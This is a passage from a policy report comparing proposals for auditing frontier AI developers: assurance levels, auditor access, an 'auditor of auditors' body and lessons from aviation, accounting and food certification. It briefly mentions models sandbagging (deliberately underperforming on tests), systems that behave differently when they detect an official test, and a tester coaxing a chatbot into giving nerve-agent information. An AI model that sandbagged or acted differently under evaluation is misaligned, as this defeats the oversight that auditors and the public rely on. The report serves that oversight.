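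*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the strengths of black-box access, which lets auditors test how a system behaves in practice, whatever its internal design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. But the paper presents black-box access as a minimum and leaves open when auditors need more, so the two papers are compatible. Google went further in 2021, telling EU legislators that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. By contrast, *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims on which governance now depends.

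The most serious objection to deeper access is the security risk. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Training methods and data are also trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can study weights without taking them away. She could develop her tests on a mock version of the model, then submit them to run on the real one on the developer's computers. Or she could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors examine nuclear facilities on site. Contracts and professional rules could impose penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. The developer's own employees may be a greater danger to its secrets than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to recruit them.

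The on-site and legal answers are fairly convincing because other industries already use them. The technical answer is less mature. Some outputs that look harmless could let an attacker reconstruct the weights, so somebody would have to rule on disputed requests. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that hides the auditor's tests from the developer and the developer's model from the auditor, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. None of these measures gives developers a reason to grant access, and Casper and colleagues expect them to limit it unless the law requires otherwise.

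### What a frontier audit should cover

The fullest framework is *Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, spent seven years at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier developers. The paper sets out eight design principles:

1. **Scope of risks.** Audits should cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, failures of information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.
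2. **Organisational perspective.** The auditor should judge the company as a whole.
3. **Levels of assurance.** Each audit should state how much confidence it provides.
4. **Access.** It should be deep enough for the auditor and secure enough for the company. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count this against it.
5. **Continuous monitoring.** Conclusions should lapse when the conditions behind them change.
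6. **Independent experts.** Lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and auditing firms should not depend heavily on one client.
7. **Rigour.** Auditors should choose their own tests and keep records that would let another auditor repeat the work.
8. **Clarity.** The board should receive the full report, and the public at least a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues checked the four risk categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The only entries outside the categories did not involve frontier AI (self-driving cars, for instance) or did little damage. This check is useful for everyday harm, but it can't show that the categories would cover a kind of disaster that has never happened. Brundage and colleagues also deliberately leave out slow changes to society, such as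 people losing skills that they hand over to AI.

The second and most distinctive principle is that the company should be the main unit of audit. Earlier frameworks included governance, but Brundage and colleagues put the company first because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the company as a whole. A developer runs many models at once, so an auditor who tests the public one may miss an internal version with fewer restrictions. The company might also relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool the week after the test. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may help with the same task as part of a larger automated system.

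They therefore want auditors to study computing hardware as well as software and governance. If a company cannot explain what some of its computers were doing last month, it may have trained a model that it did not disclose, or it may not be keeping track of its own activities. Few firms have all the skills this requires, so a lead auditor would hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. Examining all of this makes it harder to deceive auditors, but it also makes audits much larger. A company might reasonably ask how much of its business an auditor must examine before reaching any conclusion, and the paper gives no standard method for combining the findings into a single judgement.

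Under the fifth principle, an audit certificate would list the facts it depends on, such as the version of the model and the settings of its safeguards. If one of them changed materially, the certificate would be suspended or downgraded until the auditor had checked again. Auditors might review governance once or twice a year and examine each major release or accident as it happened, while software monitored for changes in between. This suits a product that changes every few weeks, but it requires a definition of a material change. Financial auditors have thresholds for deciding which errors matter, but nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI model's abilities should trigger a new audit. Auditors would be permanently busy if the threshold were low, but raising it would leave certificates in force after larger changes to the model.

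### The four AI Assurance Levels

Under the third principle, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The level describes the audit, not the company, so a thorough audit could conclude with confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible. Other schemes combine the two in one rating. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), for instance, has a four-point scale on which 1 means the auditor had too little access and 2 means access was adequate but the system fell below industry expectations. A system's overall rating is the rating of its lowest-rated stage of development.

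| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically weeks, up to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface; some internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; test logs, safety documents and decision records; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving her |
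| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs her own tests for dangerous abilities, makes a limited attempt to defeat the safeguards and interviews a few key staff. She can spot glaring problems, such as a model that writes working software for cyberattacks. She might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of attack. That result provides little evidence about the developer's other systems and may soon be out of date. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for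 frontier AI.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She repeats some of the company's own tests, asks staff whether practice matches policy, and checks that customers are using the same model she examined. She also looks for "sandbagging", which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Such an audit can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. It could support the conclusion that the company's test results were reproducible and that it followed its own release procedure, but it would probably miss a secret training run. The authors recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and in January 2026 they expected it to become feasible by the middle of the year.

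An AAL-3 audit has no fixed end. Several auditing organisations would watch major training runs and releases as they happened, and someone other than the developer would have to pay for the work. The auditors would also track the company's use of computing power, so that a large secret training run would show up as unaccounted-for computing time. They could then say that the company had trained no undisclosed model above an agreed size. This would catch most concealment, but it would not satisfy someone who believed the company would tamper with the monitoring.

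At AAL-4, the most demanding level, auditors assume that the company has the money and the motive to cheat. They inspect chips for signs of tampering, pay rewards to whistleblowers and arrive unannounced, and several teams work separately so that no single team can hide a problem. Their conclusions should hold even for fairly small hidden training runs. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China. They generally prefer private auditors, but they think governments would probably have to take part at this level because private firms lack the necessary legitimacy, enforcement powers and access to secret information.

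They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though they call the uncertainty very high. The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year, which is not much for a leading AI company, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. In January 2026 the paper estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. The main difficulty is completeness. At these levels the auditor has to know that the documents she sees are accurate and that none have been withheld, and an employee can switch off a filter or carry a model out on a USB stick in minutes. The evidence needed to check this is often what the company most needs to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial answer because they let a company prove a statement about its data without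 revealing the data, but they still take too much computing power to use at scale.

One weakness of the levels is that they combine time, access and independence, as if these always increased together. An auditor might get white-box access for one week, or spend a year inside a company that pays her and shows her only documents, and it is unclear which level either audit would reach. Grading access, information and time separately, as Charnock and colleagues do, would describe such cases better, though a single number is easier for the public to use. Brundage and colleagues call their levels preliminary sketches and want a future standards body to specify them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points to another gap. As AI does more of the research, a company's staff may no longer understand the systems they are responsible for, and none of the earlier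 proposals would have auditors check whether they do.

### One claim at three levels

Suppose a developer claims that its filter blocks at least 99 per cent of requests for help making a biological weapon, in every product that uses its new model. The numbers here are invented.

An auditor working at AAL-1 writes 1,000 such requests, and the filter misses three. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, she would expect ten misses and would see three or fewer in only about one audit in a hundred. She can therefore say with some confidence that the filter meets the claim on requests like hers. But attackers do not choose their requests at random, and one who finds a wording that works can keep using it. She has also tested only the version that the company gave her, and is relying on the company's statement that every product has the same filter.

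At AAL-2 she has months. She tries hard to defeat the filter and confirms that the model she tested is the one on sale. In the release records, she discovers that a business partner has a preview version with the filter turned off. She can report that the claim is true of the products she sampled but false as the company worded it. If she had found no exception, she would still have had to assume that nobody had hidden one.

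At AAL-4, tamper-evident records would cover all of the company's computers. Auditors could conclude that no unfiltered version had run anywhere, except perhaps on a very small amount of computing power, even if the company had tried to deceive them. Brundage discussed such deception with Lawfare as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel cars kept to emissions limits only when their software recognised an official test.

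A higher level of assurance gives more confidence that the claim of blocking 99 per cent of requests is true, but none of the three audits can show whether 99 per cent is enough. A government or standards body has to decide what developers should be able to claim.

### An auditor of auditors

If the public can't check a developer's safety, it can't easily check the quality of an audit either. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. It would set standards for AI auditors, accredit them and inspect their work, for example by having a second firm repeat an audit with the same access. It could fine a bad auditor or revoke its accreditation. The government would have final approval of the standards, but the body could pay more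 than government salaries, and Brundage and colleagues hope it could move as fast as the private sector.

They prefer this to audits by government staff partly for the usual reasons of expertise and speed. They also argue that government audits would concentrate too much power, a point that defenders of regulatory markets do not stress. Governments will already write and enforce the rules for AI and use AI for national security. To protect the new body from capture, they propose filling many of its board seats with people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and letting several governments appoint and remove members.

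The proposal partly addresses Mendelson's doubts about whether agencies can supervise private verifiers, because higher pay should attract people who can judge technical work. It does less to address her point that supervisors may not want to expose a verifier they have relied on, since the new body would itself have accredited the verifier. Sharing appointments among governments might reduce capture by any one of them, but it could produce deadlock, particularly if the governments were rivals.

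Such a body would also need legislation. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public reports on the quality of audits. One measure of quality would be whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This is a sensible stopgap, but some of the money would come from the companies being audited.

### Internal audit at AI companies

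Banks and listed companies commonly have an internal audit function, whose head reports to the board rather than to the managers being audited. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (December 2025) consider how an AI developer might set one up.

Audits can examine the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) or governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most, can delay releases and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last, but they can miss technical failures. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach, but it had not repaired a known weakness in its software. These differences support the view that a developer needs more than one kind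 of audit.

Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists as needed. Internal staff could handle the most sensitive material, while the specialists would add expertise and credibility. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing governance and slow-changing systems annually, and the riskiest areas more often. After an unexpected problem, a rapid review could give limited assurance in six to eight weeks.

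Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance by itself. The two proposals could still work together. Internal auditors are at the company every day, which would be expensive for an outside firm, and an outside auditor could check a sample of their work instead of doing all of it herself. But she would have to trust the findings she didn't check, so relying on internal audit would save money but lower the assurance level.

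### Agreement without tests

These authors agree on a good deal, including that auditors should have more than a customer's access and should study the company as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, among them Casper, Ball and staff of both Fathom and LawAI, who disagree about whether developers should choose their own verifiers. The number of authors may overstate the consensus, since the paper says that most of them do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. The frameworks are also not independent, because later ones build on earlier ones and many draw on the same few industries. If accounting turned out to be a poor model for AI, several proposals would be wrong.

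Some of the authors would also benefit if audits became common. Several work for organisations that already test AI models, and two work for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that is also among AVERI's funders, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage, the institute's founder, writes that it does not really aim to be an auditor itself, although it plans some pilot audits. People who do this work are often the best judges of what it requires, so their views shouldn't be dismissed, but their interest is a reason to want evidence beyond their agreement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

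Some of that evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Two firms could audit the same developer separately, with the same access, and compare their conclusions. A developer could secretly plant a known fault, such as a product without its filter, and see whether auditors at each level found it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* reports a prototype and early testing, which can show whether auditors can use a scheme. Whether audits make developers behave more safely is harder to establish, because it requires comparing audited developers with similar unaudited ones, and there are very few frontier developers. In October 2026, without that evidence, experts appointed by California's governor were already considering whether the state should define an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

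## Comparisons with audit systems in other industries

Governments divide auditing between public and private auditors in different ways across industries such as aviation, corporate accounting and medical devices. If these differences follow a pattern, the pattern may suggest a sensible division for advanced AI. Stein and colleagues looked for such a pattern in nine industries. Other researchers have asked what else an audit system needs once a government has decided who the auditors will be.

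### Nine audit systems

Eight of the nine systems are American. They cover civil aircraft, medical software, devices that emit radio waves, listed companies' annual reports, credit ratings, and the cybersecurity of nuclear power plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the European Union's system for very large online platforms. Stein and colleagues chose industries that governments consider critical and that file many patents, since an industry should be important and fast-moving to be a useful comparison for AI.

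In each industry they recorded who develops the audit method, who collects the evidence and who judges it. They then looked for conditions that might explain who does each task. Following Ménard's theory of hybrids, they assumed that an audit system works well when its auditors suit the conditions. Most of the conditions are hard to measure directly, so they used a proxy for each and set cut-offs for low, medium and high.

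| Condition | Proxy | Example of a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm to outsiders | Impact and likelihood of a related accident in the UK's National Risk Register | A catastrophic accident |
| Uncertainty of risk | Length of international (ISO) standards and the share still in development | Over 2,000 pages, with more than half the standards in development |
| Cost of verification | How invasive the tests are | Experiments in the place of use |
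| Sensitivity of information | Government rules on who may see product information | Access only after a security check |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index | Above 1,000 |
| Rarity of skills | Typical salary for comparable work | Above $150,000 |
| Public attention | Google News results, 2019–2024 | Over 15 million |

Criticality combines harm, uncertainty, verification cost and sensitivity. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares, so it is high when a few companies dominate. For AI, Stein and colleagues assume six developers, two with 25 per cent of the market each and four with 12.5 per cent each, which gives a high index of 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875.

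Salaries are a reasonable proxy for rare skills. The length of a set of standards is a weaker proxy for uncertainty, because long standards could mean that engineers understand the risks well. News counts also look like an unreliable proxy for public attention. A search about cybersecurity at nuclear plants returned 43 million results, 860 times as many as the 50,000 for cybersecurity in power grids, and the real difference in attention is unlikely to be that large.

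### Scores and public involvement

To compare industries, Stein and colleagues count each low rating as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and take the average. Company accounts have three mediums and four lows, for a score of (3 × 2 + 4 × 1) ÷ 7 = 1.43. Nuclear cybersecurity has four highs and two mediums in their summary, for a score of (4 × 3 + 2 × 2) ÷ 6 = 2.67. Their detailed tables include a third medium, which lowers the score to 2.57, still the highest of the nine.

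| Audit system | Average score | Steps in which the public body takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.67 | All three |
| Civil aircraft | 2.43 | All three |
| Medical software | 2.29 | All three |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | All three, though outsiders collect much of the evidence |
| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | 1.86 | Two of the three |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | Developing standards |
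| Credit ratings | 1.50 | Developing standards |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Developing standards |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Developing standards |

Public bodies do more of the auditing in industries with higher scores, and the relationship is strong. Stein and colleagues give a plausible reason. When an accident could hurt many people and the tests are costly and secret, a government cares more about independence than speed. It needs auditors who can handle the volume of work when there are thousands of companies to audit and the danger is modest.

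However, the fit is less impressive than it looks. Stein and colleagues based many of the cut-offs on the spread of these same nine cases, and they acknowledge that the categories are somewhat arbitrary. They also don't always apply the cut-offs. The risk-register entries for medical software and online platforms have the same impact and likelihood, yet harm is rated high for one and low for the other. Defence contractors are rated high for market concentration with an index of 176, while radio devices are rated low with an index of 557. Radio devices are also rated low for uncertainty, despite about 5,000 pages of relevant standards.

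Applying the published cut-offs strictly to these entries would lower medical software to 2.00 and defence contractors to 1.57, and raise radio devices to 1.71. Nuclear plants and aircraft would stay at the top. In the middle, radio devices would overtake defence contractors, although the government does less of the auditing for radio devices. The evidence therefore supports a contrast between the extremes better than a steady relationship.

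### Aircraft and radio devices

Before an airliner can carry passengers in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that it is airworthy. Checking this requires on-site inspections and flight tests, and the agency can demand information at any time. Stein and colleagues estimate that about 1,800 FAA staff do auditing work.

*Harnessing Private Regulation* (McAllister, 2014) describes how private firms certified that walkie-talkies met the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in the early 2010s. The manufacturer hired a certification body, which tested the device or relied on the manufacturer's own tests, decided whether it met the rules, and uploaded the evidence to the FCC's website. The FCC then had 30 days to overturn the decision. The certification bodies also had to test further samples for at least 5 per cent of the approvals they granted,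 and report any failures. There were 13 of these bodies in 2000 and 34 by 2012.

The number of products explains much of the difference. The FCC could not test every new phone and microwave oven itself, and a faulty one is unlikely to kill anyone. Secrecy explains less than Stein and colleagues suggest. They describe information about radio devices as less sensitive, but in their table they rate its sensitivity as high, the same as for aircraft.

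The FCC's system also had an exception for some new technologies, whose manufacturers had to apply to the agency itself until at least 2013. That year, the FCC proposed letting private bodies certify everything. Stein and colleagues describe a similar sequence in aviation, medical devices and nuclear cybersecurity, where public bodies learned from their access to companies, wrote more standardised guidance, and gradually left more of the auditing to private firms. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models are new and change often, so by this reasoning government might do more of them now than it will need to later.

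### Where advanced AI falls

Stein and colleagues give advanced AI a range of scores because they are unsure about most of the ratings. In the lowest case, five conditions are medium and two are low, which gives (5 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ 7 = 1.71. In the highest, six are high and one is medium, which gives (6 × 3 + 1 × 2) ÷ 7 = 2.86. The low score would put AI between credit ratings and power grids, where private auditors do most of the auditing. The high score is above that of nuclear cybersecurity.

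Two conditions, possible harm and the sensitivity of information, account for half of this gap, because each could be either low or high. The other uncertain ratings move by only one step. If those stay at the values that Stein and colleagues consider most likely, the results are:

| Assumption about advanced AI | Score | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Little possible harm, little sensitive information | 2.14 | Between online platforms and medical software |
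| Great possible harm, little sensitive information | 2.43 | Civil aircraft |
| Great possible harm, very sensitive information | 2.71 | Slightly above nuclear cybersecurity |

The first row shows a problem with the scoring. Even if AI could hardly hurt anyone, it would score higher than online platforms, where the public body takes part in every step. This is mainly because AI engineers earn high salaries, although Stein and colleagues also rate the risks of AI as more uncertain. High salaries are not a reason for a government to do the auditing itself, and rare, expensive skills might even be a reason to use private firms, which can pay more.

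Averaging only the four conditions that make up criticality avoids this problem but increases the uncertainty. On that measure, company accounts score 1.5, aircraft and nuclear cybersecurity both score 2.5, and advanced AI could score anything from 1.5 to 3. A government therefore can't use the comparison to work out how dangerous AI is. Whether AI seems closer to nuclear power or to accounting depends on whether one thinks that models will soon be able to help terrorists build biological weapons or that such fears are exaggerated.

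### The three-step logic

A government does not have to treat every AI audit alike, and the more useful part of the study deals with particular kinds of audit. Stein and colleagues propose three steps for each:

1. **Criticality.** Decide whether the audit is critical enough to need an independent auditor, meaning a public body or a private auditor that a public body appoints. They would let a developer choose its own auditor only if people understand the risks well and the tests are standardised.
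2. **Efficiency.** Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could build them most efficiently. A large number of audits favours private firms, especially if the auditors do not need sensitive information.
3. **Suitable auditors.** Match the needs identified so far to the types of auditor that can meet them.

Suppose an auditor wants to fine-tune a model to find out whether it could help design a dangerous virus. A mistake could be disastrous, there is no standard test, and the results might be useful to a terrorist. Stein and colleagues would give this work to a public body or its appointees. They suggest that officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer might form one team. The developer's staff would help with technical problems, but they would also be present when the auditors discuss their findings, so the officials would need to make the final judgement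 separately.

Stein and colleagues would leave most governance audits, security audits and simple black-box tests, such as benchmarks, to private auditors. A governance audit might check whether managers followed the company's procedure for approving a release. Auditors in other industries routinely do this kind of work, and the documents involved are unlikely to endanger the public. The government would accredit the auditors, set quality standards and punish auditors that fell short.

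*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a different division. Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors white-box access, and they think governments would probably have to take part only at the highest assurance level. Stein and colleagues would involve the government much earlier, whenever a test combines deep access with a serious risk. Both groups agree that someone has to see inside the models, but they disagree about whether an independent private body can be trusted with the most dangerous findings.

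The logic is sensible, but the line between the two sets of audits is not clear. A full account of the weaknesses in a developer's security could help a thief steal a model. Stein and colleagues call security audits sensitive in one place but treat most of them as safe for private firms in another. Black-box tests can also reveal dangerous information. A tester who persuades a public chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent has found something that should stay secret, even though she had no more access than a customer. A rule based on what an auditor might discover would work better than one based on how much access she has.

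The first step also leaves open whether the auditor is a public body or a private one that a public body appoints, since both count as independent. A government that struggles to hire engineers could follow this logic and still have private specialists do almost all the technical work, as long as it chose them itself.

### How many public auditors

Stein and colleagues estimate that a government in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff if advanced AI proves as critical as nuclear power or aviation. They divided the number of public staff who audit each industry by that industry's revenue, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for the American generative AI industry in 2024.

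The FAA has about 1,822 auditing staff for an aircraft industry with $63 billion in revenue, or about 29 per billion dollars. At that rate, an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue would have about 720 auditing staff. It would have about 160 at the rate for medical devices and about 1,700 at the rate for nuclear cybersecurity. At the rates for credit ratings and radio devices, which have very few public auditors, it would have fewer than ten.

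Stein and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are rough. They often divided a department's staff evenly among its listed tasks because agencies seldom publish how many people work on audits. The nuclear rate is particularly doubtful. It compares 36 officials with the $0.36 billion that Stein and colleagues estimate American nuclear plants spend on cybersecurity, which gives 100 officials per billion dollars, not the 67 they report. Using the plants' much larger revenue would make the rate far lower.

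The AI industry has also grown since 2024. If its American revenue reached, for illustration, $100 billion, it would need about 2,900 auditors at the aviation rate and about 650 at the medical-device rate. But the amount of auditing needed would not necessarily change. Revenue can quadruple because four times as many people pay to use the same model, and testing that model for dangerous abilities takes the same time however many customers it has. A price war could also halve revenue in a year when models became much more dangerous. Stein and colleagues accept that the size of the industry need not match the demand for audits.

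The number of models is a better starting point. Stein and colleagues asked eleven people at AI developers, regulators, universities and non-profits how much work an audit of one model would take. In their answers for a highly critical future, four kinds of test would each occupy 10 to 100 people for a month: expert attempts to draw out dangerous abilities, tests of how the model behaves with extra tools, studies of how people use it, and studies of its effects on society. Together, these would take one person 40 to 400 months, or roughly 3 to 33 years.

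If six developers each released four major models or updates a year, the tests would keep 80 to 800 people busy. This leaves out governance and security audits, which need only a few people each, and the work of overseeing private auditors. It also assumes that nobody can reuse a test on the next model. "Hundreds" is therefore a reasonable guess, but a government could need several times more or fewer, depending on how many models it examines and how thoroughly.

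The government would also need staff with the right skills. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which assesses medical devices directly, more than 70 per cent of the auditing team are technical specialists. Stein and colleagues suggest that a public body overseeing private auditors can rely more on generalists, but their estimates only partly support this. Technical staff are a minority in the public bodies that oversee credit ratings and radio devices, but make up 70 to 90 per cent of the staff in those that oversee company accounts and power grids. A government that leaves the testing to private firms might need fewer engineers but still need some.

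### Whether public involvement makes audits better

Stein and colleagues recorded who does the auditing but did not measure whether the audits work. They studied only nine systems, almost all in one country, although a brief comparison with the EU and the UK found no major differences. The industries differ in their history and politics as well as their dangers. A government may inspect aircraft because that is the best way to make flying safe, or because an agency took on the job decades ago and kept it.

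Aviation shows that public involvement does not guarantee effective oversight. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing their noses down. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX, but it had delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, and its own officials did not fully understand the software.

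In the classification that Stein and colleagues use, a public body takes part in every step of an aviation audit. That was formally true of the 737 MAX, but the agency's judgement depended heavily on evidence from the manufacturer's own staff. The same could happen with AI. If officials wrote a report on a model using only test results that the developer had selected, the audit would still be classified as one in which a public body judged the evidence.

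If anything, the crashes suggest that the FAA should have done more of the work itself. They don't support the case for private auditors, since Boeing's employees were even closer to the company than a hired firm would have been. The crashes are one failure in an industry where accidents are rare, but they undermine the idea that a government can secure a good audit by issuing the certificate in its own name.

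A public body can also miss a problem when it does the testing itself. NIST, the US standards agency, tested facial recognition software regularly for years without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues recount that it therefore missed a large disparity until outside researchers drew attention to it. The software could misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. NIST missed this even though no company had chosen it or paid it to be lenient.

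### Five features of an audit system

Raji and colleagues argue that the word "audit" hides too many differences in how the work is organised. They compare audit systems in finance, health, transport, environmental protection and other fields according to five features:

- **Targets and scope.** Someone has to decide which organisations to audit and against what criteria.
- **Independence.** Rules can cover who selects the auditor, who pays, and how often the auditor must change.
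- **Privileges.** Auditors may have a right to enter buildings and see records, as well as legal protection against retaliation.
- **Professional standards.** These set out the qualifications auditors need and the methods they must use.
- **Action after the audit.** The rules may require the auditor to publish the results or the company to fix what is wrong.

The choice between public and private auditors mainly affects independence. A government could choose well and still get poor audits because of another weakness. NIST's failure was one of scope, and the problem with the 737 MAX was partly a lack of access to good information.

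Nearly all the audit systems in the survey have specific standards that define what the auditor looks for. A firm checking organic food, for instance, works from a federal list of rules. Raji and colleagues contrast this with audits of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records, which can cover global warming, working conditions and executives' pay. The standards for ESG audits are so loose that a company may be able to buy a favourable report without behaving any better. An audit of whether an AI developer is "responsible" would carry the same risk.

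Every system in the survey also gives auditors some access to confidential information, such as a right to inspect a factory or read financial records. Outsiders who examine AI products have usually had no such access. The need for this access is probably the survey's clearest lesson for governments, because it applies no matter who does the auditing.

The survey also shows a drawback of relying on officials. Public agencies have limited staff, so they tend to inspect after a complaint or where they suspect high risk, whereas a government can require every company to hire a private auditor. The shortage of inspectors matters less for frontier AI than for nursing homes, because there are only a few frontier developers to inspect. It would matter more if a law covered every company that builds products on an AI model.

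Like Stein and colleagues, Raji and colleagues describe existing systems, and a feature can be common without being effective. All accounting audits might have detailed standards, for example, because accountants lobbied for them. The list from Raji and colleagues is most useful as a set of questions to ask about any proposal for AI audits, including proposals that focus on who should hire the auditor.

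### Eight American programmes

The record of private verification under government supervision is mixed. McAllister studied eight programmes at six federal agencies, using official documents and 20 interviews. In each programme, private bodies check whether companies meet a standard the government has set or adopted. The programmes cover imported food, children's products, medical devices, telecommunications equipment, products used in workplaces, organic food, and the Energy Star and WaterSense labels for efficient products.

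Most audit systems in other industries have a similar structure. An agency approves accreditation bodies, which accredit the verifiers that inspect companies or test products. In some programmes the agency accredits the verifiers itself. Either way, companies usually choose and pay their own verifiers under public oversight, much as in the leading proposals for independent verification of AI.

Several of the programmes began because the government was inspecting too little. By 2008, the FDA was inspecting foreign factories that made high-risk medical devices about once every six years, and those that made medium-risk devices about once every 27 years. Even an imperfect private inspector might improve on that. Private auditing can also improve on self-certification. Manufacturers used to declare that their own products qualified for the Energy Star label, until government investigators found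 that the system was open to fraud. Since 2011, they have needed a certificate from a third party, which must also retest each year at least 10 per cent of the models it has certified.

An FDA pilot project on farmed shrimp shows how badly private audits can go. The agency selected six certification bodies to inspect foreign producers and told them to apply American safety rules, but some used other countries' rules. FDA staff then watched or assessed 28 audits, checking for 11 skills that auditors need to spot unsafe food. Auditors showed only three of those skills in more than half of the audits. They showed an understanding of how to identify and control the product's hazards in only four of the 28.

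Nearly all the certification bodies had reported, in checklists about their own procedures, that they met most of the FDA's requirements. When officials visited, they found that most of the bodies did not fully meet the majority of those requirements. An AI regulator that accredited auditors based on their applications could also end up approving auditors that fall short of its requirements.

To find this out, the FDA sent at least four people to each body's headquarters for three to five days, so the first visits alone took between 72 and 120 days of staff time. Officials then had to arrange to observe audits in seven countries. The agency concluded that a full programme would need more staff, more training and new computer systems. Auditors of frontier AI would be fewer and probably better qualified than shrimp inspectors, but their work would be harder to check.

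Some agencies have not had the staff to do this checking. In 2010, the Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported on the organic food programme, which was supposed to visit the foreign certifiers it had accredited. Of 44 certifiers, five had never had a visit and 24 had waited more than two years for one. When officials visited, they often found serious failings, such as mislabelled products that the certifier had missed. The programme had only nine staff in 2007. These figures support Mendelson's doubts that agencies will supervise the private bodies they rely on, though the cause here seems to have been a lack of money more than of will. The department had already raised the programme's budget in 2009, and a further increase in 2010 was meant to bring its staff to 31.

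Private verification programmes can also end up little used when they are optional. The FDA let manufacturers of medical devices choose between a private inspector and its own staff, and promised those that chose a private inspector two years without a routine FDA inspection. It accredited 16 organisations, but training took so long that only eight had finished it by May 2008. By 2012 the programme was largely inactive, and a single employee ran it alongside other duties. An official who worked with the inspectors thought that they were very competent and that a compulsory programme might have created an industry of them. Voluntary certification of AI developers would need a stronger incentive, such as the protection from lawsuits that Ball proposes.

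The programmes also provide evidence about how easily a government can remove a verifier, which matters because defenders of regulatory markets rely on the threat of removal to keep verifiers honest. In 2005 an investment firm bought into Curtis-Straus, a laboratory that tested electrical products for use in workplaces. By the time of the dispute, the firm owned 58 per cent of the laboratory and 32 per cent of Legrand, which made products of the kind such laboratories test. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration warned Curtis-Straus in 2007 that it no longer seemed independent. In 2011 the agency announced a preliminary decision not to renew the laboratory's recognition, but it had not made a final decision by 2013. If revoking an AI verifier's licence took that long, the models it had approved would be obsolete before the case ended.

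McAllister found little direct evidence on whether the programmes made companies comply more often. Legislators and officials seem mainly to have hoped that they would. But she does not conclude that private verification is bound to fail, and she recommends stricter designs where breaking the rules would be more dangerous.

The US Environmental Protection Agency chose to check companies' greenhouse gas reports itself, while the EU requires companies in its emissions trading scheme to hire private verifiers. The EPA reasoned that one central reviewer would be more consistent, and that it would have to compare the reports even if private firms had verified them. Frontier AI has far fewer companies to compare, which strengthens the case for a central reviewer. But a government can check an emissions report with a spreadsheet and some knowledge of chemistry, whereas testing an AI model takes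 a team of people who may be hard to hire.

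## Experiments and statistical studies of who pays the auditor

Comparing industries can't isolate the effect of an auditor's dependence on its client, but an experiment can come closer. The best one took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed how pollution auditors worked at about half of 473 industrial plants and left the rest alone. Other researchers have looked for similar effects in the records of factory audits and credit ratings.

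### The Gujarat audit experiment

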